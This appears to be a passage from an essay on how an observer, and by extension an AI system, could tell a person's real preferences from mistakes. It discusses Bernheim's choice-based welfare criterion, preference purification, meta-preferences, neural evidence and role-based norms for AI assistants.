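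*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a hand-written model of the chooser. The same records could provide some of the data needed to measure how badly the standard models do. They should include beginners. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods assume a person's policy stays fixed, which is false of anyone still learning.

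Paid tasks can test whether observers mistake ignorance, haste or poor planning for a goal. They are less useful for studying temptation, because the researchers' payments don't determine how much someone values a dessert. If a diner orders one thing in advance but chooses another when the dessert trolley arrives, researchers would first have to decide which choice shows what she really wants before they could score an inference about her.

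## Who decides what counts as a mistake

The diner usually takes dessert when the trolley comes but usually goes without when she orders in advance. The restaurateur cannot prove which habit is the mistake by recording more of her behaviour, so he needs a standard from somewhere else. He could accept all her choices as they stand, discard only those that rest on a factual error, or go by what she thinks on reflection. He could also use a theory of what makes a life go well, or do what people expect of a good restaurateur. Each standard has serious defenders, and different standards can lead to different decisions about the trolley.

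### Where choices and judgements come apart

Workers in one field experiment chose free snacks that would arrive a week later. Whatever time of day the snacks were due, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks such as Mars bars over healthy ones such as apples more often than those who chose after lunch. Being hungry now is a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, but as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, this does not tell us whether the apple or the Mars bar was the better choice. They make the same point about an experiment with coffee mugs. The median value of a mug was $3.12 among students who chose between a mug and various sums of money, and $7.12 among students who already had the mug and could sell it back. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show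 whether the owners valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

People's choices also conflict with what they say they want. Most smokers report wanting to stop, as Zhu (2026) notes in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*. In the Facebook audit, users said they valued posts that the ranking algorithm placed lower. Citing work by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, Zhu warns that systems designed to maximise engagement may gradually lead people to overconsume things that are immediately rewarding but harmful. Zhu explains how this could happen but does not measure how many people it affects.

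What people say can mislead too. Bernheim reports pilot surveys in which people rated their happiness from 1 to 7. Very few gave a score below 4 for the present, though such scores were common for times in the past. Researchers asked one group how happy they would feel after a misfortune, and asked another how happy they would say they were. The second group gave higher scores. People who have had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel into an external bag, report being about as happy as everyone else, yet they are often willing to pay large sums to reverse it. Perhaps they now use the scale differently, so that a 4 means an ordinary day in their new circumstances.

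### The case for trusting choices

Bernheim defends choice as the standard because choosing for oneself and choosing for someone else have the same purpose. A planner choosing for a woman called Norma must weigh everything that matters to her and select one option. Norma does the same when she chooses for herself. When she answers a survey, she only finds words that fit a question. At a party she may say that wine would make her happier than soda, but then take the soda because she has to drive home, a fact her answer left out.

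This defence does not assume that Norma has a hidden ranking. She may be worried about money, pleased about her work and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall feeling of how well she is doing. Bernheim thinks that people add up these feelings only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that they may weigh them differently each time. Two choices can therefore conflict without either being a mistake, which is why Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, P*, can leave options unranked.

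The drawback is that P* doesn't rank the diner's options, so it gives no grounds for objecting to anything the restaurateur does with the trolley. Suppose she adds that she wishes she could stop eating so much dessert. Bernheim treats remarks like this as evidence about another choice: if she means it, she would rule out dessert in advance if she could. That reading is sensible, but P* still doesn't rank her options.

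Survey answers can still help when economists have no direct choices to study. Nobody chooses how likely an oil spill is, for example, so economists can't work out from direct choices what preventing one is worth to people. Bernheim suggests combining several kinds of answer, such as ratings of happiness and of life satisfaction, to predict what people would choose if they could. The economist then doesn't have to decide which rating measures well-being.

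### Discarding only factual errors

Even Bernheim does not defer to every choice. Suppose Norma has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier but now thinks the yellow box contains bananas, and she takes it because she likes bananas better than apples. Nobody is better placed than Norma to judge which fruit she likes, but she can be plainly wrong about what is in a box. Her choice counts as a mistake if it meets two conditions:

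- she misunderstood her options or their consequences, given the information she had, and
- without the misunderstanding, she would have chosen something else that was available.

If she also likes pears better than apples, taking the box was not a mistake, even though her reason was wrong. This definition avoids a common circular argument, in which economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with true preferences, and identify true preferences from choices that were not mistakes.

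An observer can often check the first condition with a factual question, such as what she thinks is in the yellow box. Regret alone does not show that she made a mistake. If she opens the box and says she would have been happier with apples, she may have changed her mind. But if she says she had forgotten about the pears and would otherwise have taken the red box, she has identified an error.

The method can also put a price on a misunderstanding. Suppose a man can buy an asset that invests $10 at 6 percent a day, compounded for 15 days, or one that simply pays $24 in 15 days. The two are almost identical, since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ = 23.97. If he would pay up to $14 for the asset described by its interest rate and up to $18 for the other, the description is affecting his choice. If he also fails a test on compound interest, Bernheim would discard the $14 and keep the $18. The man then loses money,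 by his own valuation, whenever the first asset costs between $14 and $18 and he turns it down. If every price from $0 to $24 is equally likely, his average loss is

(18 − 14)² / (2 × 24) = $0.33.

In 2015 Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi used pairs of assets like these to evaluate a lesson on compound interest. People who took the lesson understood the subject much better, and their valuations shifted in the right direction. But their decisions were no better overall, because they responded to the lesson's motivational rhetoric and shifted their valuations indiscriminately. A researcher who looked only at test scores, or who assumed that people ought to save more, would have called the lesson a success.

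Factual tests can even support a nudge, which changes how options appear without changing the options. Suppose a man who knows little about finance saves nothing, but saves 10 percent of his income after seeing advertisements that show happy pensioners on cruise ships. He makes both decisions without understanding their consequences. An adviser then explains the consequences without recommending anything, and the man chooses to save 8 percent. He would take 10 percent over nothing if those were the only options. Judged by his own informed choice, the advertisements improved his decision.

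Bernheim sets a demanding standard for proving that a choice was a mistake. The economists Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when the shelf price includes sales tax than when it is added at the till. They treated the purchases made without tax on the label as the mistaken ones. Bernheim objects that, according to their own survey, shoppers know about the tax. Perhaps a label that includes tax makes people think about giving money to the government, and so changes how they weigh the purchase. To prove a mistake, the researchers would need evidence that shoppers did not think of the tax at the shelf.

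Bernheim is just as reluctant to call present bias a mistake. Doing so assumes, as many economists do, that a person's long-run view is the true one. One could equally say that people are happiest living in the moment and overthink when they plan, and people tend to regret having worked too hard. He makes an exception for addiction because of the separate evidence about drug cues.

On this view, the diner makes no mistake if she knows how badly she sleeps after dessert. Yet Bernheim is willing to say that an American who steps in front of a London bus misunderstands his situation, even though he knows where British traffic comes from, if he explains that he wasn't thinking about consequences. The diner could say the same about a tart. If failing to have a fact in mind counts as misunderstanding the situation, giving in to temptation can be a factual error, and the restaurateur may discard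 the trolley evenings. If it doesn't, the test detects ignorance but not weakness of will. The definition doesn't make clear whether it counts, and the advice about the trolley depends on the answer.

### Is there a rational self underneath?

Many behavioural economists would go further and ask what she would choose if she were thinking clearly. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Hausman, who supports a version of this approach, calls it preference purification. It is appealing because it lets an outsider correct people's choices without replacing their goals, and a smoker who wants to stop seems to be asking for that kind of help.

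Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then give him the attention, information, intelligence and self-control he lacks, and call the result SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he can't calculate a single answer without knowing how much enjoyment a given gain in health is worth, and better reasoning may not tell him that. Since he has the same feelings as Joe, he may still lean towards whichever food is displayed more prominently, without making an error.

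Infante and colleagues also doubt that the inner agent has any basis in psychology. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, reflective ones. The slow processes evolved later and seem mainly to help when the fast ones run into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason why they should contain a complete set of preferences, as the rational self is supposed to. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. For instance, when competing companies sell the same energy under complicated tariffs, it is reasonable to assume that customers would rather pay less.

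A defender of purification can reply that it doesn't require belief in an inner agent. If the diner cares about sleeping well, knows that dessert keeps her awake and regrets eating it every time, then skipping it fits her other attitudes better, however her mind produces them. This is a good reply when her attitudes agree. But if she also regrets the desserts she turned down, she could make her attitudes consistent by favouring either choice. The critique is therefore strongest against the claim that purification always yields an answer, and weaker against Bernheim's test, which checks only whether a particular misunderstanding changed a particular choice.

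### Preferences about preferences

The forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes letting the person decide what counts as a mistake. A machine would start from the preferences her behaviour reveals and adjust them for bias, but it would treat an influence on her choices as a bias only if she regarded it as one. For example, people can be prejudiced and wish they weren't, and the diner may wish that the sight of a tart didn't affect her.

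Such wishes are called meta-preferences, and they can conflict as well. In a well-known joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie over blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Many people would not want to choose like that. But someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake out of politeness, like Erna leaving the last apple, may see nothing wrong with letting the other options affect her choice. By approving of this exception, she expresses a preference about her meta-preferences. The proposal lets higher levels overrule lower ones, but leaves open how to weigh them. For example, a person may want to procrastinate less, but not if it would dull her imagination.

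A machine could also influence the answers through its choice of questions. One option in the proposal is to limit the machine to data it can no longer affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. But her behaviour reveals only some of her meta-preferences, and if the machine asks what she would have endorsed last year, its questions can influence her answers again.

Bernheim's argument about guilt is another reason for doubt. If the diner feels guilty whenever she could have resisted dessert and didn't, her request to keep the trolley away is no better evidence about her well-being than an ordinary order. The restaurateur may think it unlikely that she feels this way, but he can't tell from her choices. He still has good reason to take the request seriously if she makes it in the afternoon, at the table and again the next morning, because a passing mood wouldn't explain the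 repetition.

### What brain data could add

Since choices and words leave so much open, some economists hope to find the answer in the brain. Zhu examines how far this could work, using a model in which people act on a mixture of two utilities:

utility acted on = λ × long-run utility + (1 − λ) × short-run utility.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and may fall when a person faces temptation. The present-bias account of the diner has this form. When the trolley is beside her, dessert has a short-run utility of 4.47 and a long-run utility of −2.77. With λ = 0.5, the mixture is 0.85, which fits her choices there. The embarrassment account also gives 0.85, but without any conflict between two utilities.

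Brain signals could help distinguish these accounts. Zhu proves that two models which predict the same choices can be distinguished if they predict different brain signals for those choices. The proof assumes that measurement noise is well behaved and that researchers fix in advance how the signals may reflect the quantities in each model.

Even if scans confirmed the present-bias account, the restaurateur would still have to decide whether the −2.77, the 0.85 or the 4.47 measures what dessert does for her welfare. Zhu shows that no data of this kind can settle the matter. The probability of any set of choices and brain signals depends on how her mind works, not on the evaluator's welfare criterion, so the data are equally likely under every criterion, however much is collected.

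Brain research has not even settled which model of smoking is right. In one model, cues trigger smoking against a person's long-run interest. In another, called rational addiction, smokers weigh up the whole future and decide to smoke. Both can produce the same behaviour, including the same stated wish to stop. They imply different brain signals, but the existing evidence comes from animals and from people looking at smoking-related cues, not from young people deciding whether to buy cigarettes. Britain passed its Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts tobacco sales by date of birth, without any brain measurements in the official assessment.

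### A theory of what is good for people

The British government judged the Act mainly by its effect on health. As Zhu recounts, it valued each extra year of life in full health at £70,000 and projected that the Act would prevent 154,800 deaths in England by 2100. It also noted that more than 80 percent of smokers started before they were 20. A standard based on health doesn't require the government to work out which of a smoker's choices express her real preference.

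The best argument for such a standard is that people's preferences may result from bad circumstances. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argue that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. Someone who has lived under oppression may sincerely say that she wants nothing better, and neither her choices nor her considered judgement would reveal the harm. According to Infante and colleagues, Hausman also denies that well-being consists in getting what one prefers, since people can prefer things because of a false belief or knowingly act against their own interests.

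Choosing the theory is difficult because philosophers have argued for thousands of years about whether well-being consists of pleasure, some broader state of mind or a world that matches one's wishes. Bernheim sees an advantage in relying on choice, because each person can apply her own answer. A standard that counted only health would keep the dessert trolley away from anyone who sleeps badly after dessert, however much she enjoys it. Political support for such a standard can also be short-lived. New Zealand passed a tobacco law of the same design in December 2022 and repealed it in March 2024, before the provisions took effect.

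### Roles and shared standards

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether there is always a preference to find. In its account, a person judges her options by several values, such as health and beauty, weighs these against one another as far as she can, and then acts. Her preferences result from this process, so they can change with the situation, and a ranking of her options leaves out her reasons.

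Sometimes the weighing gives no result. Suppose a woman must choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between them without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher income in one country would settle the matter, and it may not. No utility function can describe her preferences, because it gives each option a number, so it must rank one option higher or rank them equally. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites experiments that found gaps like this in people's preferences.

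For narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people usually know how to trade quality against cost, and the paper accepts that a machine can learn a single reward function. For a general assistant that helps someone over a long period, it recommends aiming instead for the standards that suit the assistant's role. A good assistant helps the person make a hard choice for herself rather than pretending to know the answer. It can put her values ahead of a passing request, and it may refuse to harm others for her.

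Such standards can guide a machine even when a person's preferences don't settle what it should do. The restaurateur could keep the trolley away because a good host honours a guest's request, without deciding whether dessert is good for her. Chatbot training already works partly this way, since the people who compare answers mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether it serves their own interests.

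But a machine has to infer these standards from what people do and say, just as it would have to infer their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself describes people's comparisons as data from which machines learn an approximation of the standard. If most of the people who judge answers overlook some forms of discrimination, a machine may learn that discriminatory answers are harmless. Their judgements alone don't show whether they hold a bad standard or misapply a good one. Norms have an advantage over private preferences because people state them, argue about them and correct one another in public. An observer can compare many people's accounts of the same norm, though those people may all share a prejudice.

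As the paper acknowledges, many norms are also oppressive, so someone has to decide which ones a machine should follow. The paper proposes that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate and agree on its standards. This takes the decision away from the observer and makes it a political one, which seems right for a system that serves millions of people. In the restaurant, the standards depend largely on the restaurateur's role. Custom allows a dessert seller to wheel desserts past anyone, but people would expect a dietitian to keep them out of a client's sight if the client asked. The restaurateur and the diner would have to agree on his role before its standards could determine where he should put the trolley.
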